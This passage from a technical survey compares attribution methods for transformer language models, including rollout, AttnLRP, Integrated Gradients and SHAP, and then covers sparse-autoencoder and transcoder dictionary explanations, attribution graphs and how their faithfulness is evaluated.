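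Other methods divide the output itself among the tokens. ALTI-Logit splits the logit into the contributions of each attention and feed-forward block, then traces only the attention contributions back to the tokens. DecompX (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) tracks how much each input token contributed to the vector at every position, through every layer to the output. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues) applies LRP to the whole transformer, with special rules for attention.

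| Method | Value vectors | Feed-forward layers | Negative scores | Specific to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | No | No | No | No |
| ALTI | Yes | No | No | No |
| GenAtt | Through gradients | Through gradients | No | Yes |
| TransAtt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ALTI-Logit | Yes | Counted but not traced to tokens | Yes | Yes |
| DecompX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

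On Llama 2, the gradient accounts for most of AttnLRP's improvement over rollout. Rollout scored −0.64 on IMDB and −3.49 on Wikipedia, GenAtt scored 1.61 and 9.79, and AttnLRP scored 2.50 and 10.93. GenAtt therefore closed 72% and 92% of the gap between rollout and AttnLRP. GenAtt also beat Integrated Gradients on both datasets. On BERT, TransAtt had an average AOPC of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for rollout. The correlation between TransAtt's rankings for different classes was between 0.06 and 0.34, compared with 1.00 for rollout.

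### Why removal tests favour SHAP

SHAP computes its scores from the model's outputs on partial texts, and most of the metrics use the same kind of output. If both use the same removal operator, SHAP's scores are in effect computed from a sample of the outputs used to test them.

KernelSHAP's weights strengthen the connection. For a text of $M$ tokens, all the sets of size $s$ together receive a weight of

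$$\frac{M-1}{s(M-s)}.$$

For a 20-token text, the versions with one token missing have a total weight of 1, while those with half the tokens missing have a total weight of 0.19. The regression therefore gives the most weight to nearly complete and nearly empty texts. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the same kinds of text when the evaluator selects only a few tokens.

The results fit this account. SHAP beat Integrated Gradients in the image test and in Zhou and Shah's comparison, both of which remove parts of the input. KernelSHAP only matched random scores in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rewriting test, and its lead over chance shrank when Delaunay's audit used a mask string instead of deletion. These studies differ in many ways besides the operator, so they do not prove the account. A direct test would compute SHAP with one operator and score it with another on the same model.

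SHAP's advantage may be fair, since someone who wants to know what happens when words are masked should prefer a method that measures this. But it doesn't show that SHAP is also more faithful to other changes.

### Gradients at unfamiliar points

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path through embeddings that belong to no real word, which can help or harm the explanation. Achtibat and colleagues also tested a simpler method that multiplies the embedding by its gradient and uses only the real input.

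| Model and data | Measure | Embedding × gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | Area between curves | 0.12 | 1.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Area between curves | 0.18 | 4.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Top token in the answer | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | Top token in the answer | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, the measure is how often the highest-scored token lies in the marked answer, which assumes that the model relies on that passage. Integrating along the path improved the results in the first three rows but made them much worse on Flan-T5, where Integrated Gradients was only slightly better than random scores (0.03). The gradient at the real input was evidently useful, so the problem must lie in the other points on the path, the reference input or the approximation of the integral.

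Achtibat and colleagues blame noisy gradients, which can change sharply between nearby inputs in a deep network. Averaging gradients over several inputs should reduce this noise, but the effect depends on which inputs are used. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the real input, scored −2.22 on Wikipedia.

Choosing better settings is difficult in practice. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because its results depend on the reference input and other settings, which a user cannot tune without knowing the right answer.

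### How methods share credit

Methods can divide joint effects differently even with exact calculations and the same reference input, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do for $p$ and $q$ in the toy model. Transformers contain many joint effects because every attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value vector. The weight depends on the words that direct attention to a position, and the vector depends on the information at that position.

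An earlier version of LRP for transformers treats the attention weights as constants, so all the credit goes to the value vector. AttnLRP splits the credit equally between the attention weight and the value vector, which is also the Shapley value of a product of two factors when the reference is zero. It then passes the weight's half back to the words that determined what the head attended to. When a question directs the model to a passage, the earlier version credits mainly the passage, while AttnLRP can also credit the question.

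Arras and colleagues tested these rules on about 29,000 sentences in which a model predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. They used each method to explain the difference between the two logits and checked how highly it ranked the verb's subject. The score is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so it is 1 if the subject always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
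|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP, attention constant | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit was best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differed between such similar architectures. Attention sinks may partly explain it, because in their example heat maps for Llama, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the special token that marks the start of the text. It is also uncertain whether the subject is the right answer, since a model could use another word, such as "these", to tell that the subject is plural.

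An error in the known answers can easily distort a comparison. An earlier version of the test used the first subject in the sentence as the known answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Two theoretical results

#### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that the scores from attention flow, the slower alternative to rollout, are Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. They also showed that raw attention weights and the effects of removing one word at a time are Shapley values only in trivial cases.

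Attention flow and SHAP both give Shapley values, but for different games, so they don't necessarily measure the same thing. SHAP divides the model's output among the input tokens. In the attention game, the players are positions in one layer and the payout is the total flow through them. Flows through different positions in the same layer add up, so each position's Shapley value is its own flow.

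The Shapley axioms therefore guarantee a fair division of attention, but attention may have little to do with the output. In the toy model, $m$ would receive the largest flow of any input token although it has no effect on the output. Like rollout, attention flow does not use value vectors, feed-forward layers or the output class.

#### A limit on complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature changed slightly, no rule based on the method's scores can be sure to beat random guessing.

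More precisely, a user applies a rule that turns the scores into a yes-or-no answer. The rule is correct at one rate when the true answer is yes and at another when it is no. In the worst case over the possible models, these two rates add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

The same problem arises when removing words. Consider two models with two tokens, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

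$$F_1 = 0.5p + 0.5q, \qquad F_2 = 1.5p + 1.5q - 2pq.$$

Both models output 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give $p$ and $q$ scores of 0.5 each in both models. But removing $p$ lowers the output of $F_1$ from 1 to 0.5 and raises the output of $F_2$ from 1 to 1.5, so a user cannot tell from the scores alone whether removing $p$ will lower or raise the output.

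The theorem rests on three assumptions. The class of possible models must include models that have the same scores but behave differently near the input, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The reference input must lie mostly outside the region the question is about. The user must know nothing about the model beyond the scores. If the user knew that tokens contributed independently, as in $F_1$, the scores would predict the effect of every removal exactly.

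The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not imply that the methods usually fail on trained models. For example, Integrated Gradients found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM classifiers of Bastings and colleagues. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they do show how very small changes to the input affect the output. It does not cover rollout either, but this is no advantage, since rollout's scores do not depend on the output being explained.

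The most reliable way around the theorem is to test the model directly. To find out whether removing $p$ would lower the output, a user can remove it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then answering it with repeated runs. An attribution is still useful for choosing which of the many possible removals to try.

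## Explaining a prediction with dictionary features and testing the explanation

A token attribution can show that "Palm Coast" made "golfing" more probable, but not why. The model might have responded to the warm climate, the number of retired people or merely the word "Palm". A dictionary explanation is meant to distinguish between these possibilities by naming directions inside the model that were active on the prompt and affected the output.

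Single neurons would be simpler to name, but many respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that superposition is the cause. A layer with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, their directions have to overlap, which causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at once. Each concept is then spread over many neurons, which each help represent many other concepts too. Researchers still dispute how far this holds, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes a case for neurons.

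### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions, without labels, from the activations that pass between a model's layers. In the standard version, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set out, it encodes an activation $h$ as a list of feature strengths $z$ and decodes the strengths into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

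$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and training sets the directions, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vectors $b$. It does so by minimising

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Each direction $d_j$ has length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without switching any feature off.

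A TopK autoencoder directly limits the number of active features by keeping the $k$ highest encoder scores and setting the rest to zero. If $k$ is 2 and four features score 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 0.4, their strengths are 5.0, 3.0, 0 and 0. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines public autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 features on each token. At two middle layers, their reconstructions miss 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance in the activations.

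A transcoder has the same form, but it encodes the input to a feedforward block and reconstructs the block's output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as imitating a step of the computation, instead of reconstructing an activation as an autoencoder does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to every later one. When they replaced all the feedforward blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

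### From active features to an explanation

To explain a prediction, a researcher picks a layer and a token position, encodes the activation there and gets a short list of active features. The next step is to score them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect of a feature as the change in an output $m$ when its strength changes from $z_j$ to $z_j'$:

$$\text{effect}_j = m(x \mid z_j = z_j') - m(x).$$

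In one of their examples, $x$ is "The teacher", $m$ compares the log-probabilities of "are" and "is", and $z_j'$ is the feature's strength on "The teachers". If there is no second sentence, $z_j'$ is zero and the formula describes feature ablation.

Measuring every effect takes a model run per feature. A gradient estimates them all from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\text{effect}_j \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\,(z_j' - z_j).$$

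Marks and colleagues found this accurate except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects. Integrated Gradients with ten points was much more accurate there, so they used it for their experiments. SHAP can also score features.

These methods work the same way for features as for tokens. A reference of zero is easier to defend for features than for words, because nearly all features have zero strength on any given token. But switching off a few features at a time can still create a combination that never occurs when the model runs normally.

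A feature also needs a label. Researchers usually read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model write a description, which they test by using it to predict how strongly the feature activates on other texts. Cunningham and colleagues report the correlation between predicted and actual activations for five features. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, but the equally convincing "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one description scored −0.11. A dictionary explanation can therefore identify the right features but describe them wrongly.

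#### Tracing features back to tokens

Features leave the reader one step short of the text. An attribution graph fills this in by linking tokens to features, features to later features and those to the output. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the target's encoder score. A source of strength 2 with a weight of 0.5 adds 1. The links into a feature add up to its score because the method holds the attention weights at their values for this prompt, and the transcoder stands in for the feedforward blocks.

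Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for producing that word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show because they treat attention as fixed.

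The features never reproduce the model exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which carry whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. With these nodes, the graph's output matches the model's on the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, since the errors differ for every input. Matching outputs also don't show that the graph and the model use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph. The effects were generally qualitatively consistent with it, with some deviations.

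### Testing the features

Unlike word removal, feature ablation should be compared with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error also changes the output. Suppose three active features add 2, 1 and −1 to the logit of the predicted token, and the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses adds 0.5. The logit is 2.5 in the original model and 2.0 when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Setting the second feature to zero in the reconstruction lowers the logit to 1.0. This is 1.5 below the original model, but a third of that difference comes from the reconstruction error. Comparing with the unedited reconstruction gives the feature's correct effect, 1.0.

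Researchers also test the reconstruction itself. The usual measure is the added loss,

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}(\hat h) - \text{CE}(h),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Zero is best. A low average can hide large errors on the prompt under study, so Makelov and colleagues test single tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They run the model on the reconstruction alone to see whether it is sufficient for the task. Then they remove the reconstruction, leaving only an average activation and the error, to see whether it is necessary. If the model still answered correctly, the features would have missed what it used.

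Their autoencoders found interpretable features for this task but gave less control over the model than dictionaries built from labelled names and positions. Some of the autoencoders learned only the stronger of two relevant concepts, even when the difference in strength was slight. If the dictionary has no feature for a cause of the prediction, no method of scoring features can recover that cause.

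#### Comprehensiveness over features

Comprehensiveness and AOPC carry over from tokens to features. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, remove the top $m$ features and compute

$$\text{nComp} = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\setminus m}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_\varnothing|},$$

where $\ell_0$ is the target token's logit under the full reconstruction, $\ell_{\setminus m}$ is the logit without the top features and $\ell_\varnothing$ is the logit without any. They use $m = 32$. Their nAOPC averages the same ratio over eight values of $m$ from 1 to 128. Starting from the reconstruction also removes the problem of reconstruction error.

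This score can exceed 1. In the example with three features, $\ell_0$ is 2 and $\ell_\varnothing$ is 0. Removing the two supporting features leaves only the opposing one, so the logit is −1 and nComp is $(2+1)/2 = 1.5$. Removing all three gives a score of 1. A score above 1 means that removing the top features lowered the logit further than removing all the features, usually because the remaining features lower the token's logit. It does not mean that the explanation accounts for more than 100% of the output.

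Lim and colleagues' formula for nAOPC allows scores above 1, unlike the normalized AOPC of Edin and colleagues, but none of the nAOPC scores that Lim and colleagues report exceeds 1. On one test, four methods had an nAOPC of exactly 1.000 and an nComp between 1.68 and 1.89, which suggests that the software caps nAOPC at 1.

Marks and colleagues test a whole set of features instead. They keep the chosen features $C$, set all the others to their average values and measure

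$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the output of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the output with every feature at its average. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. But some of those nodes were error nodes, each of which carries a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes between layers severely damaged the model. A circuit for one sentence type that was small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes, preserved only 21% of the performance.

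Random controls also matter when testing feature labels. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counted how often changing a labelled group of features suppressed the expected output. Changing either a labelled or a random group suppressed it almost every time, so the count was no evidence for the labels.

### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on features

Few studies check feature scores against measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) did so for GPT-2 Small on SST-2 film reviews, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from the feature strengths at its last token. One probe was linear, and the other had a hidden layer and used 116 features that were active in at least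 5% of reviews and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then scored the features for each probe with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, and averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews. To measure the real effects, they increased the strength of one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful", with the unedited reconstruction as the control. The table gives rank correlations between scores and effects over the 116 features, using absolute values for importance and signed values for direction.

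| Scores | Probe | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Hidden layer | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | Hidden layer | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient × input | Hidden layer | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| All three | Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe's own weights | Linear | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients tie on importance, and both correlations are weak. Only these two correlations and those of 0.256 and 0.410 are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the feature at every token instead of only the last, the importance correlations for the hidden-layer probe fell to 0.210 and 0.152 and were no longer significant.

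None of the three methods predicted direction, possibly because the scores were averaged. For the linear probe, each averaged score is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean strength in the 2,000 reviews and in 100 reference reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. The probe's weights, which don't depend on this difference, did predict direction.

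Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem, and Xie and Al-Moubayed found that they predicted the direction of the measured effects better than averaged scores did. Among active features, however, their correlation with that direction was only 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other. The gap was large mainly because the averaged scores tended to predict the wrong direction, with correlations of −0.311 and −0.438.

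The methods agreed with one another much better than with the effects. For the hidden-layer probe, the rank correlation between SHAP and Integrated Gradients was 0.617. For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula and so agree perfectly, but their correlation with the effects was only 0.256. Agreement between methods is therefore not evidence that they are faithful.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients explained a probe, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's output. The probe may rely on features that predict sentiment but barely affect whether GPT-2 predicts "wonderful" or "awful". The common practice of treating an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the model therefore failed here, but these results don't show that either method misdescribed the probe.

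#### Edits with a known cause

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the cause of the change was known. They either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or appended a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They treated the features whose strength changed as the correct answers and measured AUROC, the probability that a feature that changed gets a higher score than one that did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

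| Edit | SHAP, single sentence | Averaged scores | Probe's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Word deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

The scores recover insertions well but barely recover deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position could also explain the difference, because they read the features at the last token. An appended clause ends there, whereas a deleted word may have stood much earlier. Inserting words in the middle of the sentence would distinguish between the two explanations. The measure used for comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-2's preference between the two adjectives moved in the expected direction for only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions.

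### Features on unfamiliar text

A dictionary reflects the text it learned from. Lim and colleagues show that on other kinds of text, such as financial filings, the model's activations vary along different directions, which the old dictionary captures poorly. They measure the mismatch by taking the $r$ main directions of the new activations and the $r$ main directions of the dictionary and computing

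$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F,$$

where each $\Pi$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto those directions and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. With one direction each, $\Delta$ is 0 if they coincide and $\sqrt 2$ if they are perpendicular. With 64 directions the maximum is 11.31.

For a GPT-2 transcoder, the mismatch was 5.89 on its training text and 9.97 on HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to induce false answers. For a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, it was 9.76 on the training text and 10.95 on HaluEval, so the change of text accounts for much less of the autoencoder's mismatch.

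Their repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, leaves the encoder alone, so the same features are active with the same strengths. It changes only the directions that the features write, in two steps:

1. It rotates the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new activations, choosing the rotation that moves the dictionary least.
2. It refits the directions by least squares, so that the existing strengths reconstruct the new activations as well as possible. Penalties keep the result close to the rotated dictionary.

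This needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and no gradients. A run took half a second for GPT-2, not counting the search for settings. The table compares the original dictionary with the repaired one.

| Model and explainer | Text | nAOPC | nComp | Added loss (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | Recent web pages | 0.857 → 0.960 | 1.017 → 1.494 | 0.0281 → 0.0167 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | Financial filings | 0.975 → 0.981 | 1.025 → 1.618 | 0.0201 → 0.0009 |
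| GPT-2, transcoder | HaluEval | 0.735 → 0.871 | 0.737 → 0.963 | 0.0473 → 0.0014 |
| GPT-2, autoencoder | HaluEval | 0.930 → 0.953 | 1.134 → 1.303 | 0.0406 → 0.0017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoder | HaluEval | 0.572 → 0.597 | 0.789 → 0.794 | 0.0652 → 0.0602 |

The fall in added loss is the clearest gain on GPT-2. The increases in nComp are harder to interpret. On the financial filings, the score was already above 1, so the increase to 1.618 means the remaining features oppose the token more strongly, which isn't obviously an improvement. The nAOPC on the same text rose by less than 1%.

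The repair makes little difference on Llama. For autoencoders on HaluEval, nComp rose by 15% on GPT-2 but by only 0.6% on Llama. The Llama increase could be noise, since Lim and colleagues used a single random seed. They also chose the settings for each text partly by nComp on held-out data, which favours the repair on that metric.

Lim and colleagues call the mismatch $\Delta$ the "faithfulness gap", but their test of each step separately shows that it doesn't measure faithfulness. On HaluEval with the GPT-2 transcoder, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but lowered nComp from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 but raised nComp to 0.85. Both steps together raised nComp to 0.96. The features of a rotated dictionary together cover the right directions, but what each one writes may no longer match its strength.

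### Certifying a reconstruction

Added loss is an average over a sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask whether the reconstruction preserves enough to guarantee something about the original model on all text of the same kind. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, using only features that appeared in a calibration sample, and prove that with high probability

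$$R(M) \le \hat R + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\hat\eta + \text{sampling margin}.$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's true average loss, and $\hat R$ is the measured loss with the reconstruction in place. $\hat\epsilon$ is the average difference in loss that the reconstruction causes, and $\hat\eta$ is the share of new texts that need a feature missing from the calibration sample. $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits.

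For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the first three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, and the margin for 10,000 texts brings the limit to 7.92 bits. The certificate counts as informative if this limit is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens. For layer 4, the first three terms alone add up to 26.29 bits. Layers 8, 12 and 16 fail in the same way, so no amount of test data could certify any of these four layers. The choice of layer made much less difference on GPT-2 Small.

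Beating a uniform guess is an easy test to pass. Layer 20 of Llama passes it, although the model's top prediction stays the same after reconstruction only 36% of the time. The failures may also be exaggerated, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied a TopK rule to every autoencoder, including those trained without one. They stress that the certificate applies to the reconstruction as a whole and does not show whether any single feature is meaningful or causes the output.

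### Unstable attribution graphs

An attribution graph predicts how later features change when an earlier one changes. Li tested this prediction on TopK autoencoders and found that zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. The usual graph assumes that the selection stays the same. In the example with scores of 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 0.4, lowering the second score by 0.2 brings it to 2.8, so the third feature is selected instead. The second feature's strength falls from 3.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9, but the graph predicts only a drop of 0.2 in the second.

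Li's margin graph applies the predicted change to every score and then applies the TopK rule again. On the middle layers of Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in predicted strengths from the usual graph's 0.739 to 0.121. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. The usual graph's error comes mainly from the TopK rule. With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score instead, the usual graph's error was 0.075.

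The margin graph predicted the features better than the usual graph did, but it predicted the model's output worse. When Li put the predicted strengths back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form, the margin graph's average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When a feature enters or leaves the selection, the reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction and cancels much of the jump. The test kept the old reconstruction error, so the jump remained.

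Rewording a prompt also moves features across the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, keeping 128 features instead of 32 improved the reconstruction but lowered this rate from 64.5% to 49.7% for rare features. Active features nearest the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Training the autoencoder to keep active features ranked above their closest competitors raised the rate for rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

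*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) looks for a stable core in the attribution graphs of reworded prompts. The strength of "core" features changed by 41% on average, compared with 122% for random features and 202% for "variant" ones. The paper sorts features into core and variant by how much their strength varies, so this order was expected. The 41% change in even the steadiest features is more informative.

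Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds also give different graphs. Li rewrote each feature of one autoencoder as a combination of the other's features, which recovered 85% of the first autoencoder's graph (by squared size). Recovery fell to 47% when the second graph contained only the features its own autoencoder had selected, as in published graphs. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of that drop, while adding back a random 10% reversed 11%.

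## Whether dictionary explanations beat the token methods

No published study appears to compare a dictionary explanation of a language model with Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention rollout on the same faithfulness metric. Xie and Al-Moubayed come closest, but they used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to score dictionary features, not as alternatives to a dictionary. The main baselines for the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer were other dictionaries.

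The evidence for dictionary explanations consists of gains over other methods, on tests that differ between studies. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, used a dictionary to explain which medical codes a model assigns to clinical notes. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, used one to explain diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease. Sula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, used one to explain image classifiers. The meaning of a gain depends on the comparison method, the metric, whether the test removed the same thing for both methods, and whether it had a random control.

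| Study | Compared with | Metric | Same thing removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Removing whole tokens | Change in the predicted code relative to other codes | No | Yes, but not matched in size |
| Mamalakis and colleagues | The same attribution methods without a dictionary | Stability and sparseness | No removal test | None |
| Sula | An attention-gradient method | Three faithfulness metrics | Yes | Shuffled dictionary |

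### Medical codes

Hospitals label patient records with standard codes for diagnoses and treatments. Wu and colleagues studied a RoBERTa model with 110 million parameters that assigns these codes using label attention, which gives each token a separate attention weight for every code. The weights sometimes highlight odd words, such as "and" for a code for wound infection after surgery.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features on the model's final token embeddings. Token attribution could only have shown that "and" mattered, but the autoencoder showed that one of the features active on that token concerned wounds that fail to heal, information the token's embedding had presumably picked up from the surrounding words.

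Their method, AutoCodeDL, uses label attention to choose the tokens and the dictionary to explain them. To test it, they subtracted dictionary features from the embeddings of the highlighted tokens:

$$\tilde x = x - z_j d_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's strength and $d_j$ its direction. They then divided the fall in the probability of the top code by the total change in the probabilities of all the other codes. A higher ratio is better, because removing a feature for depression should affect the codes for depression and leave those for wound infections alone.

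| Removed from the highlighted tokens | Fall in top code | Change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, standard autoencoder | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| Features, SPINE autoencoder | 0.862 | 2.703 | 0.319 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| Whole tokens | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Random features | 0.845 | 387.901 | 0.002 |

The best dictionary's ratio is only 3% higher than the ratio for whole tokens. SPINE, an autoencoder with a different sparsity penalty, barely beats principal components, which are the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these ratios, so the differences could be noise.

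The comparison is also uneven, because removing a feature takes away part of an embedding, while removing a token takes away all of it. The smaller edit may disturb the other codes less even if the feature has no particular meaning. An evaluator could check this by scaling down each highlighted token's embedding until the change is as large as the one from removing the feature.

Choosing the right tokens with label attention contributed much more to precision than choosing which part of them to remove. When Wu and colleagues removed features from all tokens instead of only the highlighted ones, the ratio fell from 0.326 to 0.005 for the standard autoencoder and from 0.319 to 0.061 for SPINE.

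The random control is also weak evidence for the dictionary. Removing a random feature amounted to adding noise, and it changed the other codes about 150 times as much as removing a learned feature did. An edit of the same size in a random direction would have been a harder test.

The dictionary did worse than whole tokens on sufficiency. Wu and colleagues kept only the explanation's part of the embeddings and measured how far the top code's probability fell. It fell by 0.143 for the standard autoencoder and 0.462 for SPINE, but rose by 0.012 for whole tokens. It also rose by 0.029 for random features, which suggests that this test cannot be used to separate good explanations from meaningless ones. Wu and colleagues say the result raises questions about how the embedding space works.

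The dictionary has a clearer advantage in another experiment. Wu and colleagues collected 12,891 common words, such as "and", that label attention had highlighted for a particular code. They checked whether that code was among the ten codes most closely linked to any of the word's highly active features. The standard autoencoder's features met this test for 91% of the words, compared with 53% for principal components and 37% for random features.

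Part of this lead may come from the size of the dictionary. Wu and colleagues counted a feature as highly active if it was in the top 3.5% for that word. This allows up to 215 of the dictionary's 6,144 features but only about 27 of the roughly 768 components in each alternative, so the dictionary has more chances to include the right code. A better comparison would allow each method the same number of features.

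### Stable explanations of diagnoses

Mamalakis and colleagues used a dictionary to improve token scores instead of replacing them. Their model, ModernBERT, uses text generated from clinical records to classify people as having Alzheimer's disease or not. They applied six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, first to the activations of the last layer and then to the features of a sparse autoencoder. They traced the feature scores back to the input tokens.

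The stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the input or output, and lower is better. The sparseness metric is higher when the scores concentrate on fewer tokens. None of these metrics tests faithfulness, since an explanation can be stable and wrong.

Adding the dictionary made almost no difference to Integrated Gradients or SHAP. With or without it, both methods had an input-stability score of about 5.6 and an output-stability score of about 16.93. The paper reports extremely small p-values for the dictionary's effect on both methods, but a difference can be consistent enough to produce a small p-value and still be too small to matter.

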